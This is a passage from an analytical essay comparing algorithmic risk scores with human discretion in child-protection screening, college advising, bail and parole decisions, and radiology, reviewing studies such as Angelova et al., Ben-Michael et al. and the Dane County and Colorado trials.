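Under these assumptions, the expected value of context shrinks to zero as the number of characteristics grows. Suppose there are 20 characteristics, all nonstandard, and the human sees 10. The person being assessed could still have any of $2^{10}$ = 1,024 profiles, and the human's estimate is the average of $f$ over all of them. An average of so many unrelated values is close to the overall mean, whichever 10 characteristics the human sees.

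The human can choose from more than 600,000 sets of ten or fewer characteristics, but the highest of $K$ such averages exceeds the mean only in proportion to $\sqrt{\log K}$, which grows very slowly. If the values of $f$ are independent and the averages roughly normal, the best possible choice raises the estimate by at most about 0.16 standard deviations of $y$. With 40 characteristics, of which the human sees 20, the limit is about 0.007 standard deviations.

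Iakovlev and Liang find that if the person wants an accurate evaluation, the algorithm's larger set of inputs beats even the best-chosen questions once there are enough characteristics. When the human sees 10% of the characteristics and the algorithm sees 90%, they report that this happens with as few as 14 characteristics, under mild conditions on the person's payoff, though the inequality in their theorem already holds at 12. People who dislike risk and whose payoff depends only on the evaluation, such as workers whose pay is set equal to it, prefer the human instead, because an evaluator with less information gives less variable results.

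The theorem ranks the evaluators but doesn't show that the gap between them is large. By the same argument, an algorithm that sees 12 of 14 characteristics averages over four profiles and explains a quarter of the variance in $y$, while one that sees 90 of 100 averages over 1,024 profiles and explains about 0.1%. When there are enough characteristics, the algorithm explains almost as little of the variance as the human does. Real tools don't follow this pattern. The Colorado tool has several hundred inputs and an AUC of 0.76, and most of its predictive power comes from a family's past contact with child protection. Information about risk seems to be concentrated in a few characteristics, contrary to the assumption of exchangeability.

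Iakovlev and Liang show that context can keep its value when people know something about what matters. This can happen when the relevant characteristics are few enough to cover in one conversation. If only ten unusual facts bear on whether an applicant can do a job, an interviewer can ask about all ten. Context also keeps its value when someone knows whether a fact makes an outcome more or less likely. In their example, a patient lived near Chernobyl in 1986 and knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease. That fact changes the estimated risk however many other characteristics the patient has.

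Much of the evidence at a hearing is of this kind. Everyone in the courtroom knows that a threat to a witness counts against release and that a confirmed place in a treatment programme counts in favour. The theorem is therefore a weak argument against hearing such evidence, but a better one against open-ended interviews in which an official tries to form an impression of the person without knowing which details predict anything. The model also leaves out human error and facts that the algorithm is not allowed to use, so it can't replace evidence from real offices.

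### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The child-protection hotline in Allegheny County receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Call workers decide whether to investigate each call. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to predict whether a child will be placed outside the home or reported again. The tool displays a score from 1 to 20. If the placement score is 18 or more, it also displays a flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

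The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros for information that was on file, so the tool had displayed wrong scores, though most were close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports up to December 2017 in which workers had a choice, and compared them with the scores the workers had seen.

Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

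These figures alone don't prove that workers noticed errors. Workers who never looked at the score would also have investigated more of the underscored cases, because those children were at greater risk. But the tool clearly affected decisions. Before August 2016, workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have deserved a flag, and afterwards 71%. They seem to have used the score without relying on it completely. They could still hear the caller's account and look up the correct records, but the study can't separate the two sources' contributions. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that many of the workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed. Staff who have always had a score might be worse at catching its mistakes.

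Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) returned to the data with a more careful statistical analysis in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and found that the fault had not affected cases at random. Suppose two cases should both have displayed a 15, but one displayed a 10. By their estimates, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for the underscored case. If investigated, its odds of leading to services or a reopened case were about 2.8 times as high. The underscored cases were apparently riskier than even their correct scores indicated, and workers picked up on some of that extra risk. Because this analysis holds the correct score fixed, it is better evidence than the 2020 comparison that workers have information the algorithm lacks. However, it still judges workers' decisions by later decisions of the same agency, which exist only for families the agency investigated.

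There is much less evidence about needless investigations, because the tool wrongly displayed a flag in only 41 reports. Workers appeared to investigate these more often than similar reports without a flag, and the investigations led to services less often. This is weak evidence, but it is compatible with the 2020 result, because workers may have resisted wrong flags more than correct ones and still have given the wrong flags too much weight.

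The fault shows why officials should keep access to the original records, but not that they should override a working tool, since repairing the queries would have corrected every score at once. One attempt to test whether workers improve on correct scores gave an unstable result. In an analysis led by Hao-Fei Cheng, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers using it were right for 46.5%, judged by the outcomes the tool predicts. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* and got 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. They concluded that the data could not settle which was more accurate.

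A finding about race still held after the correction. If the county had investigated every case with a high score, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. Part of this difference could arise because relying on the tool alone would have led to more investigations of children of both races. But Fogliato and colleagues kept the number of investigations the same and compared reports involving Black children with all other reports. They still found a gap of 15 points for the tool alone and 9 for workers using it. A smaller gap doesn't mean that the workers predicted risk better, though a county may value it for its own sake.

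### A score that leaves out the allegation

The Colorado tool resembles Allegheny's, but Grimon and Mills tested it in a randomised trial with 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed new reports and chose which families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could also see a score from 1 to 20, based on the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years.

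The teams could look up nearly everything that went into the score, and they also knew the current allegation. Under state law, the agency must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score. It should not investigate a new report that describes nothing the law counts as abuse or neglect, even if the family has a long history and a high score.

Children did better when the teams could see the score. Hospital admissions involving injuries fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). These results are encouraging but not overwhelming, particularly since Grimon and Mills specified the six components in advance but not the index that combines them.

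The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores. They didn't do it by following the score, since they investigated no more families overall and no more of those with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, although nobody gave investigators the scores. The teams' notes also mentioned siblings, custody and new developments in the family's situation more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the allegation. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty, which fits this explanation.

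The trial directly compares only teams with and without the score, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone. They supposed that it would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. They also assumed, generously to the algorithm, that children whom only the workers would have investigated would have been no worse off without the visit. Under plausible assumptions about the benefit of an investigation, the teams with the score still did slightly better, though the difference was well within the margin of error. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and algorithm together outperform either alone. Because the estimate was generous to the algorithm, even a tie is some evidence that workers add something, but the trial provides much stronger evidence that the score helps them.

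The tool would probably predict better if it included the allegation, but Grimon and Mills think its narrow inputs may have been an advantage, because workers knew exactly what the score left out and felt responsible for supplying it. This remains a conjecture, since the trial didn't test a version with the allegation. A county that adds the allegation should at least tell the workers, or they will count it twice.

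### What college advisers learn from students

At Georgia State University, advisers learn about students by talking to them. The university took part in a trial of an intensive advising programme that combined algorithmic alerts, regular reviews of students' degree plans, and prompt help. Of the students who entered in 2016, the university assigned 520 to specially trained advisers and 517 to ordinary ones. After four years, students in the programme had, on average, grades 0.16 points higher and six more credits than the other group. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher.

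Those effects can only be attributed to the programme as a whole, since the trial did not vary the advisers' discretion separately from the alerts and extra attention. Georgia State was also the only one of the eleven participating institutions with significant benefits. Schechtman and colleagues therefore searched the advisers' logs of 5,269 meetings for signs that advisers had used information an algorithm would not have.

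They call an adviser's action "expertly targeted" if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of something the algorithm doesn't know, and it helps because of that same fact. Recommending an easy course to everyone wouldn't qualify, even if everyone got a better grade. The timetable with nearby classrooms would qualify if it improved the student's results. They also prove that data on student records, actions and outcomes can never establish all three conditions. An action may appear to improve grades when both merely reflect the same hidden fact about the student.

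Such data can rule out targeting. The researchers paired students who had nearly identical records at enrolment, then repeatedly swapped the advisers' actions within pairs at random. If the real actions match later results no better than the swapped ones, there is no sign that advisers knew anything extra. Five of the 20 types of action passed this test. Four of them were associated with grades: drawing up a degree plan, correcting a schedule, discussing problems with progress, and asking the student to make an appointment. The fifth, recommending a schedule, was associated with returning the next term. These five types made up 67% of all the actions in the analysis.

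Advisers did not necessarily use private evidence two thirds of the time. Three of the five actions were associated with lower grades, either because advisers had spotted students in trouble or because the advice did harm. Students who ask for help with next term's schedule are also likely to return whatever the adviser says. But the advisers' written comments show that they considered personal circumstances, career goals and money problems, which supports the more favourable reading.

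The researchers also didn't have the tool's actual risk scores, so they matched students only on what the university knew at enrolment. If an adviser reacted to a failed course in the first term, the test would count the grade as outside information, even though the university had it on file and could have given it to an algorithm. The 67% therefore includes both evidence only the adviser had and recorded facts left out of the comparison.

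### When a language model reads the whole file

Conventional risk tools miss a lot partly because they need facts in coded fields. A language model can read a caller's account, ten years of case notes and the transcript of a hearing, so it can use much of the evidence that previously only officials had. The allegation in Colorado, for example, was left out of the score because of where the county stored the text. A transcript also includes the voicemail, the offer of housing and the defendant's explanation for a missed court date. It leaves out tone and demeanour, but these can mislead a judge as easily as inform one.

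Case files are incomplete, however. Advisers at Georgia State wrote only 1,888 comments for their 5,269 meetings, so at least 64 percent of the meetings had no written comment. Even a model given the whole file would have no record of what the student and adviser discussed in most of them. An agency could require fuller notes, but that would take time away from the conversations, and some people would say less if they knew everything would be recorded.

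A model that only reads is also limited to the answers to questions that someone has already asked. Models that hold conversations can ask their own questions, and Iakovlev and Liang acknowledge that this blurs their distinction between people and algorithms. They infer from their theorem that someone who wants accuracy should choose a conventional algorithm with many inputs over a conversation with ChatGPT that reveals only a few. But a model that reads the full file and then asks questions can have both the many fixed inputs and the few chosen ones, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the conventional algorithm to it.

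Finding a fact doesn't establish how much it should count. The Colorado tool's developers estimated its weights from about 500,000 past records. There is no comparable set of records for a rare fact like a threatening voicemail, so both the model and the judge must estimate its importance from general knowledge. An agency could test whether its officials still contribute anything by adapting the Georgia State test to match cases on all the information the model was given.

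As models process more of the case file, an official who studies the same file will mostly find facts that the recommendation already reflects. The official is more likely to learn something new by making inquiries outside the file. A benefits examiner could phone the employer, or ask the claimant whether the payslips in the file are theirs. If the payslips belong to someone else with the same name, neither the examiner nor the model could have found the error from the file alone.

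## Whether overrides improve bail and parole decisions

Officials who have evidence an algorithm lacks can improve on its recommendations, but they can also mistake noise for evidence. Researchers can't determine which happens more often in bail or parole decisions by directly counting the overrides that turned out right, because they can't observe what detained people would have done if released (the selective labels problem).

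### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose an algorithm would release 100 people. A judge releases 80 of them, of whom 10 reoffend, and detains the other 20. The algorithm's reoffending rate would have been between 10%, if none of those 20 reoffended after release, and 30%, if all of them did. The court's records can't narrow that range because the 20 were never released.

The 20 defendants the judge detained may differ from the 80 released, because the judge had some reason for detaining them. A researcher who assumes the two groups are alike would put the detained group's rate at 12.5%. If the judge recognised real danger, the true rate is higher and the assumption makes the algorithm look better than it is. If the judge detained people who were safer than average, the assumption makes the algorithm look worse. The error therefore depends on the judge's skill, which the researcher is trying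 to measure.

Selective labels also limit what judges can learn from their own overrides. When a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice and the person reoffends, the court often finds out. But when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, no later event can show that the detention was a mistake.

One response is to calculate upper and lower limits by assuming the best and worst cases for everyone in detention. In the data that Angelova and colleagues used to study bail judges, these limits are too wide to be useful. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

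A better approach uses the fact that many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge's defendants are then alike on average, so a lenient judge's results show what would have happened if a strict judge had released some of the people he or she detained. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), an influential study of bail in New York City by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, used this approach. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 people and a strict judge releases 80. An algorithm can pick out the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, which leaves 80 people whose outcomes are on record. If fewer of them offended than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that their algorithm could have reduced pretrial misconduct by up to 25% without detaining more people, or detained up to 42% fewer people without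 more misconduct.

The New York judges never saw this algorithm, and its releases were only simulated. Evidence about overrides has to come from judges who received a recommendation and did not follow it.

### Each judge against the algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues studied such judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, whose pretrial agency began providing risk scores in the mid-2000s. Their 2023 working paper covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The abstract of the 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies* has the same main findings, but the detailed figures here come from the working paper.

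The city's tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrest, about 16% of defendants. Of these defendants, 54% were released anyway, while 12% of those recommended for release stayed in jail. Overall, the judges overrode 18% of recommendations, slightly more often to detain than to release.

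A judge may agree with the algorithm about who is riskier but want to release more or fewer people overall. Overrides of this kind reveal a preference and don't test the judge's predictions. To set them aside, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge $j$ with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here $M_j$ is the share of people released by judge $j$ who then miss court or get arrested. $M_{s(j)}$ is the share who would have done so if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. The score cutoff that produces this number is $s(j)$. A positive $\Delta_j$ means the judge's departures from the algorithm's ranking led to more people missing court or getting arrested.

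Holding the release rate constant also removes the need to decide how bad each kind of error is. If a judge and an algorithm each release 80 of the same 100 people, and the judge's 80 include two more who reoffend, the judge must also have detained two more people who would not have reoffended. Each extra release of someone who reoffends comes with one extra needless detention, so whoever has the lower misconduct rate does better, however one weighs the two errors.

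The records show $M_j$ but not $M_{s(j)}$, because judges detained some people with low scores. To estimate $M_{s(j)}$, the researchers took everyone at or below a given cutoff and plotted, for each judge, the share released against the misconduct rate among those released. If a judge had released everyone in this group, that rate would be the rate for the whole group. Many judges came close to releasing everyone, so the researchers drew a line through the 62 points and extended it to 100%. The estimated misconduct rate is 13.8% (standard error 0.8) for the people whom the tool recommends releasing and 14.7% (standard error 1.0) for all defendants.

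By this measure, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5), or 15% of the average rate of 15.9%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have had less misconduct if they had released the same number of people at random.

The comparison with chance is the most startling result and the least certain. Random release would produce a misconduct rate of 14.7% at any release rate, so judges can only average 15.9% if the people they detain are safer than the people they release. Since 83% of defendants were released, the two figures imply that only about 9% of those detained would have committed misconduct if released. But a standard error of one percentage point in the rate for all defendants becomes about six points in the rate for the 17% who were detained. The estimate of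 nearly 70% has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be 45% or 95%.

The finding that most judges do worse than the algorithm is more certain. The estimate is 90% of judges, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

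Cash bail may explain part of the poor results. The study counts people as detained if they stayed in jail because they couldn't pay. If a judge sets the same bail for a risky defendant who can pay it and a safe one who can't, the risky defendant is released and the safe one stays in jail, even if the judge assessed both correctly. The judges with the worst results did especially badly when they set cash bail.

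Another possibility is that the judges were pursuing goals other than preventing misconduct. The city's law forbids this, since bail judges there may consider only the risk of misconduct, whereas sentencing judges in Virginia, for example, may weigh other aims. Judges might also care more about some offences than others, but when Angelova and colleagues weighted misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they grouped defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. Judges could still have had a goal that varies within these groups, such as sparing people who would lose a job, but it would have to be common to explain why so many did worse.

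Luck doesn't explain the differences among judges either. A judge whose misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the first half of their cases was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the second half (standard error 0.27). The estimates for individual judges are still too noisy to identify the good ones reliably, which is a problem for any agency that hopes to measure overrides routinely.

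Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating release decisions at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences and missed court dates a year. Alternatively, the city could release everyone, which would free about 1,950 more people a year and lower the misconduct rate among those released from 15.9% to 14.7%. The number who offend or miss court would still rise, from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would be free.

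### What the better judges did differently

To see what separated good judges from bad, Angelova and colleagues classified judges as low-skill if they had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise. The high-skill judges' misconduct rate was on average 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's (standard error 0.7), while the low-skill judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

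Judges in the high-skill group overrode the algorithm about as often as those in the other group, and at similar risk scores. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree and previous work as a prosecutor did not clearly predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group (standard error 12), the only statistically significant difference in background. Judges' backgrounds would therefore be of little help to a court that wanted to give discretion only to good judges.

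High-skill and low-skill judges also used the tool's inputs in much the same way. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from those inputs alone. For both groups, the predicted decisions would have been slightly worse than the tool's. The judges' actual decisions were better than predicted in the high-skill group and worse in the low-skill group. Since the model already had every recorded input, the difference probably came from evidence that only the judges saw, which helped some of them and misled others.

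These judges had little private evidence. They usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that included the scores, the details of the charge, the defendant's address and any warnings from a pretrial officer. The hearing took place by video, generally lasted less than five minutes, and almost never included a prosecutor. The judges would seldom hear anything like the threatening voicemail in the earlier example.

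Even so, the two groups interpreted the same report differently. Low-skill judges were harder than high-skill judges on people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted much. They were more lenient towards people charged with violence against an adult and people whom the pretrial officer had flagged as a concern, although both facts predicted misconduct. In terms of Bayes' rule, they gave too much weight to evidence with a likelihood ratio near 1 and too little to informative evidence.

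They may also have overreacted to vivid events. Judges sometimes handle a case in which a person awaiting trial has been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime. Judges learn almost nothing about later defendants from such a case, and usually a different judge had released the person. Yet their release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points (standard error 1.7) over the next four shifts, mostly for low-risk defendants, before returning to normal. Rates fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and barely changed among high-skill judges, though each estimate is uncertain by about two points. The extra detentions brought no detectable drop in misconduct among the people released.

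A survey of 28 of the judges is consistent with this. High-skill judges reported giving less weight to defendants' race and more to mental health, substance abuse and money when deciding whether to set cash bail. The survey is weak evidence on its own because it covers so few judges and relies on their own accounts of what they consider.

High-skill judges may also have done better because of the release conditions they set, apart from how well they predicted misconduct. Among defendants with the same score, they were 9 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision, whereas low-skill judges were 10 points more likely to set cash bail. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, those choices account for some of the high-skill judges' success. That would be a benefit of discretion, but a city could get some of it by having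 the tool recommend those conditions.

### The Dane County trial

A trial in Dane County randomized whether the judge received the algorithm's output. Ben-Michael and colleagues used 1,891 cases from this trial to study how often judges imposed cash bail correctly. They count cash bail as correct if the person would have offended after release on a signature bond, and as a false positive otherwise.

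Random assignment offers a way round selective labels. In both halves of the trial, the same share of people, apart from chance, would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of them got either a signature bond, which makes the judge's success visible, or cash bail, which hides the judge's error. If $TN$ is the share of all cases with a visible success and $FP$ the share with a hidden error, the two add up to the same total with the algorithm (1) and without it (0), so

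$$FP_1 - FP_0 = TN_0 - TN_1.$$

For every 100 people, if judges with the algorithm give signature bonds to three more who don't need cash bail, they must give needless cash bail to three fewer. Nobody can count the needless cash bails in either half, but researchers can measure the difference between the halves.

The difference was close to zero. Judges who had seen the recommendation departed from it less often, but they did not make significantly fewer needless cash bail decisions or miss significantly fewer offences. Recommendations can change decisions more than this, as Albright found for lenient bail recommendations in Kentucky in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

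Because the algorithm decided no cases alone, researchers can only narrow its performance down to a range. Judges decided 943 cases without seeing the algorithm's recommendation. In 195 of them, the judge gave a signature bond where the algorithm recommended cash bail, so the outcomes are on record. Suppose 70% of these people, or 137, stayed out of trouble. The algorithm would have given all 137 needless cash bail. In another 89 cases, the judge set cash bail where the algorithm recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved on one. Even if all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, so that the judges' cash bail was needless each time, the algorithm would still have produced 48 more needless cash bails than the judges.

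The total number of errors is harder to compare. In the 195 cases, the formula would have made 137 errors, 79 more than the judge's 58. In the other 89, it could have made anywhere from 89 fewer errors than the judge to 89 more. Overall, the formula might have made between 10 fewer errors than the judge and 168 more.

The real estimates, which use more information, follow much the same pattern. The main text of the published version reports results for new crimes. For that outcome, the formula alone would have led to clearly more needless cash bail than the judges' decisions did. Its rate of missed offences was not clearly different from the judges' rate, and neither was its total error rate, except for some groups such as non-white defendants. The results were similar whether or not the judges had seen the recommendation.

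Whether the judges or the formula is preferable therefore depends on how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a missed offence. For new crimes, the judges are clearly preferable if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad. The 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. If the two errors are equally bad, the judges are clearly preferable only for violent crime. The preprint's introduction says this is also true for missed court dates, but the threshold of 1.63 does not support that. The formula was not clearly preferable for any outcome at any weight the researchers tried.

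The result for violent crime is less impressive than it looks, because almost any harsher rule would do worse in this comparison, however well it ranked people by risk. Only about 5% of the people in the trial were arrested for a new violent offence, while the formula recommended cash bail for 36% and the judges set it for 25%. If about 5% would also have offended violently on signature bonds, then at least 31 of every 36 cash bails the formula recommended were needless by this measure, as were at least 20 of every 25 the judges set.

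Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, to decide the same cases from the PSA's inputs. Its decisions were also harsher than the judges' and included more needless cash bail. The model had none of the evidence from the hearings, and newer models are far more capable, so this result is a poor guide to what a current model with the full case file would do.

These analyses use interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results for cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. Decisions again changed modestly when the court saw the algorithm's output. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, the share given signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%, mostly because more were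 given cash bail of $500 or less. But 28% of people committed new crimes when the court had the output and 27% when it did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA seems to have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. Cash bail also seems to have deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5% would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, moving 13 of every 100 people from signature bonds to cash bail would prevent less than one offence.

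Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, even if the person would pay and offend anyway, so a decision can be correct by this measure without being useful. They acknowledge that a better measure would account for what happens under both decisions, but it would require stronger assumptions. The unchanged crime rate also can't show whether judges became better or worse at recognising risk, because even much better decisions might have prevented few offences.

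### How both results can be right

In the mid-Atlantic city the algorithm did better than most judges, and in Dane County it did no better and in some respects worse. The two results are compatible, mainly because Angelova and colleagues test the algorithm at each judge's release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues test it at the threshold that Dane County built into its formula. An invented example with 1,000 people, of whom 250 would reoffend if released, shows how much this matters:

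| Who decides | People detained | Needless detentions | Missed offences | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Algorithm at the judge's release rate | 250 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Algorithm at its own, harsher threshold | 360 | 230 | 120 | 350 |

The algorithm ranks people better than the judge does, so it makes fewer errors when both detain 250 people. But at its own threshold, it detains 360 and makes more errors than the judge. This judge would score worse than the algorithm under Angelova and colleagues' method, but better in a comparison like the one in Dane County.

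The judge's overrides reduce errors here from 350 to 320. But the agency could reduce them to 300 by raising the algorithm's threshold for detention and having the judge follow it. When officials keep overriding in the same direction, the agency should first check whether the threshold is wrong. Most of Dane County's overrides were towards leniency, and a formula that recommended cash bail less often would have made many of them unnecessary. The judges may also have ranked people better than the PSA did. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method could help test this separately, because it works for any rule whose recommendations researchers can compute, including one that recommends cash bail for only 25% of people.

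The harsher threshold may be the better choice. In the example, it leads to 70 more needless detentions and 40 fewer missed offences than the judge's decisions, so it is preferable if a missed offence is more than 1.75 times as bad as a needless detention. A court that holds this view would want judges to stop overriding towards leniency. Angelova and colleagues deliberately exclude such disagreements from their measure, so it doesn't reflect whether judges corrected a bad threshold or ignored a good one.

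The two places also differ in their tools and court procedures. The mid-Atlantic city developed its tool using data on its own defendants and updated it several times, and its scores predicted misconduct nearly as well as a more complex machine-learning model. Dane County used a national tool that seems to have worked poorly there, and a weak tool is easier to improve on. Dane County's prosecutors and defence lawyers received the algorithm's output when the judge did, whereas the city's judges mostly decided from a report before anyone spoke. Judges who hear arguments from both sides may have more useful information that the algorithm lacks, although neither study tests this.

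The two studies also measure different outcomes. Angelova and colleagues look at whether defendants were released, which depends partly on whether they could pay, while Ben-Michael and colleagues look at which type of bond the judge ordered. Because Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges, they could also find a skilled minority even though judges did poorly on average. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat the Dane County decisions as those of a single judge, so their analysis can't show whether some officials there used their discretion much better than others.

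### Prediction mistakes in New York

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes in New York City bail decisions. This is evidence about judges' skill, but the study doesn't test overrides. Judges are counted as making such mistakes if their decisions couldn't be those of someone with accurate beliefs, some private evidence and a consistent view of how bad each error is. For example, suppose a judge releases a group of defendants who often offend and detains another group who would seldom have offended even on the most pessimistic assumptions. If no reasonable difference in how the judge values the two groups can explain this, the judge must be misjudging their risk.

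Rambachan's 20% is consistent with Angelova and colleagues' 90% because it is a minimum, covering only judges whose decisions no private evidence could justify. A judge can pass this test and still predict less well than an algorithm. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, Rambachan studied judges who had not seen the algorithm used for comparison. The result therefore shows that some judges misread the recorded facts, but not how they would respond to a recommendation.

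For parole, Laqueur and Copus's *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* compared the New York State Parole Board's decisions with predictions from an algorithm they had trained to predict arrests within three years of release. They estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate among the people it released. Parole allows an unusual check on selective labels, because many people whom the board refuses eventually leave prison when their sentences end. Laqueur and Copus could therefore test whether the algorithm also predicted arrests among these people. The check is imperfect, since they were older by then and left prison under different conditions.

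The parole board never saw this algorithm either, so the study shows how much better the board could have predicted arrests, but not whether it overrode advice wisely. Refusing parole to a low-risk prisoner also isn't necessarily a prediction mistake, since the board may have refused because of the seriousness of the original crime.

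## How seeing a recommendation changes an official's judgement

Seeing an algorithm's recommendation may change how an official reads the rest of the case. Officials can catch the algorithm's errors only if their own view stays partly independent of it. If a caseworker thinks a family is dangerous mainly because the screen shows a score of 19 out of 20, the caseworker's agreement is no check on the score.

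A recommendation can change an official's judgement without making it worse. A judge who raises a probability estimate from 20% to 30% after seeing a score of 45% may be following Bayes' rule exactly, or may have moved too far or not far enough. Researchers can't tell which without knowing how much information the score added to what the judge already knew.

### Anchoring and stopping early

People who see a number before estimating something tend to stay close to it, even when the number is irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments in which judges or jurors showed this effect. They also cite a study that used errors in guideline calculations to look for anchoring in real criminal sentences, and found evidence consistent with it. Real sentences are harder to interpret than experiments, because a judge who doesn't know about a calculation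 error has good reason to give the guideline some weight. Risk scores raise the same difficulty, since they usually carry some information.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a benefits examiner sees "income too high" on the screen and never opens the payslips. This is an error of judgement if the examiner believes the output is more reliable than it is. But an examiner who knows that 1% of outputs are wrong, and has 40 other claims waiting, may have decided that checking isn't worth the time. The claimant gets an unchecked decision in both cases, but accurate information about the error rate would help only the mistaken examiner. The other needs more time or a stronger reason to check.

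### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

The most detailed evidence on how experts combine an algorithm's output with their own judgement comes from medicine. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. The experiment varied whether they saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

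The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each of several conditions. It used only the image, so only the radiologists had the patient's history. They knew this, and before they started they saw 50 examples of the AI's output and had to pass a comprehension test.

Most of the radiologists (159) saw different patients in each arm. Another 33 diagnosed the same 60 patients in all four arms, in sessions at least two weeks apart, and 35 diagnosed 50 patients first without the AI's predictions and then with them. In the last two groups, the researchers could see how the AI changed a radiologist's view of the same patient.

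Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. This avoids the selective labels problem because the specialists assessed every patient. However, a radiologist who noticed something most of the specialists missed would be counted as wrong.

Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, which confirms that their private evidence was useful. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its predictions narrowed the average gap between their estimates and its own by about 18%. Yet their average accuracy did not improve. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, but reduced it when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been confident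 that nothing was wrong less accurate.

More information can't make someone who applies Bayes' rule correctly less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have misused the predictions. To find out how, the researchers estimated the weights in

$$\log(\text{new odds}) = d\,\log(\text{odds from own evidence}) + b\,\log(\text{likelihood ratio of AI's prediction}).$$

With correct updating, $b$ and $d$ are both 1, and the likelihood ratio counts only what the prediction adds to the radiologist's own evidence. The estimates were 0.26 for $b$ and 0.88 for $d$, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. The equation also fitted best when the likelihood ratio ignored the overlap between the prediction and the radiologist's evidence. The radiologists had seen the same X-ray as the AI but treated its prediction as independent evidence.

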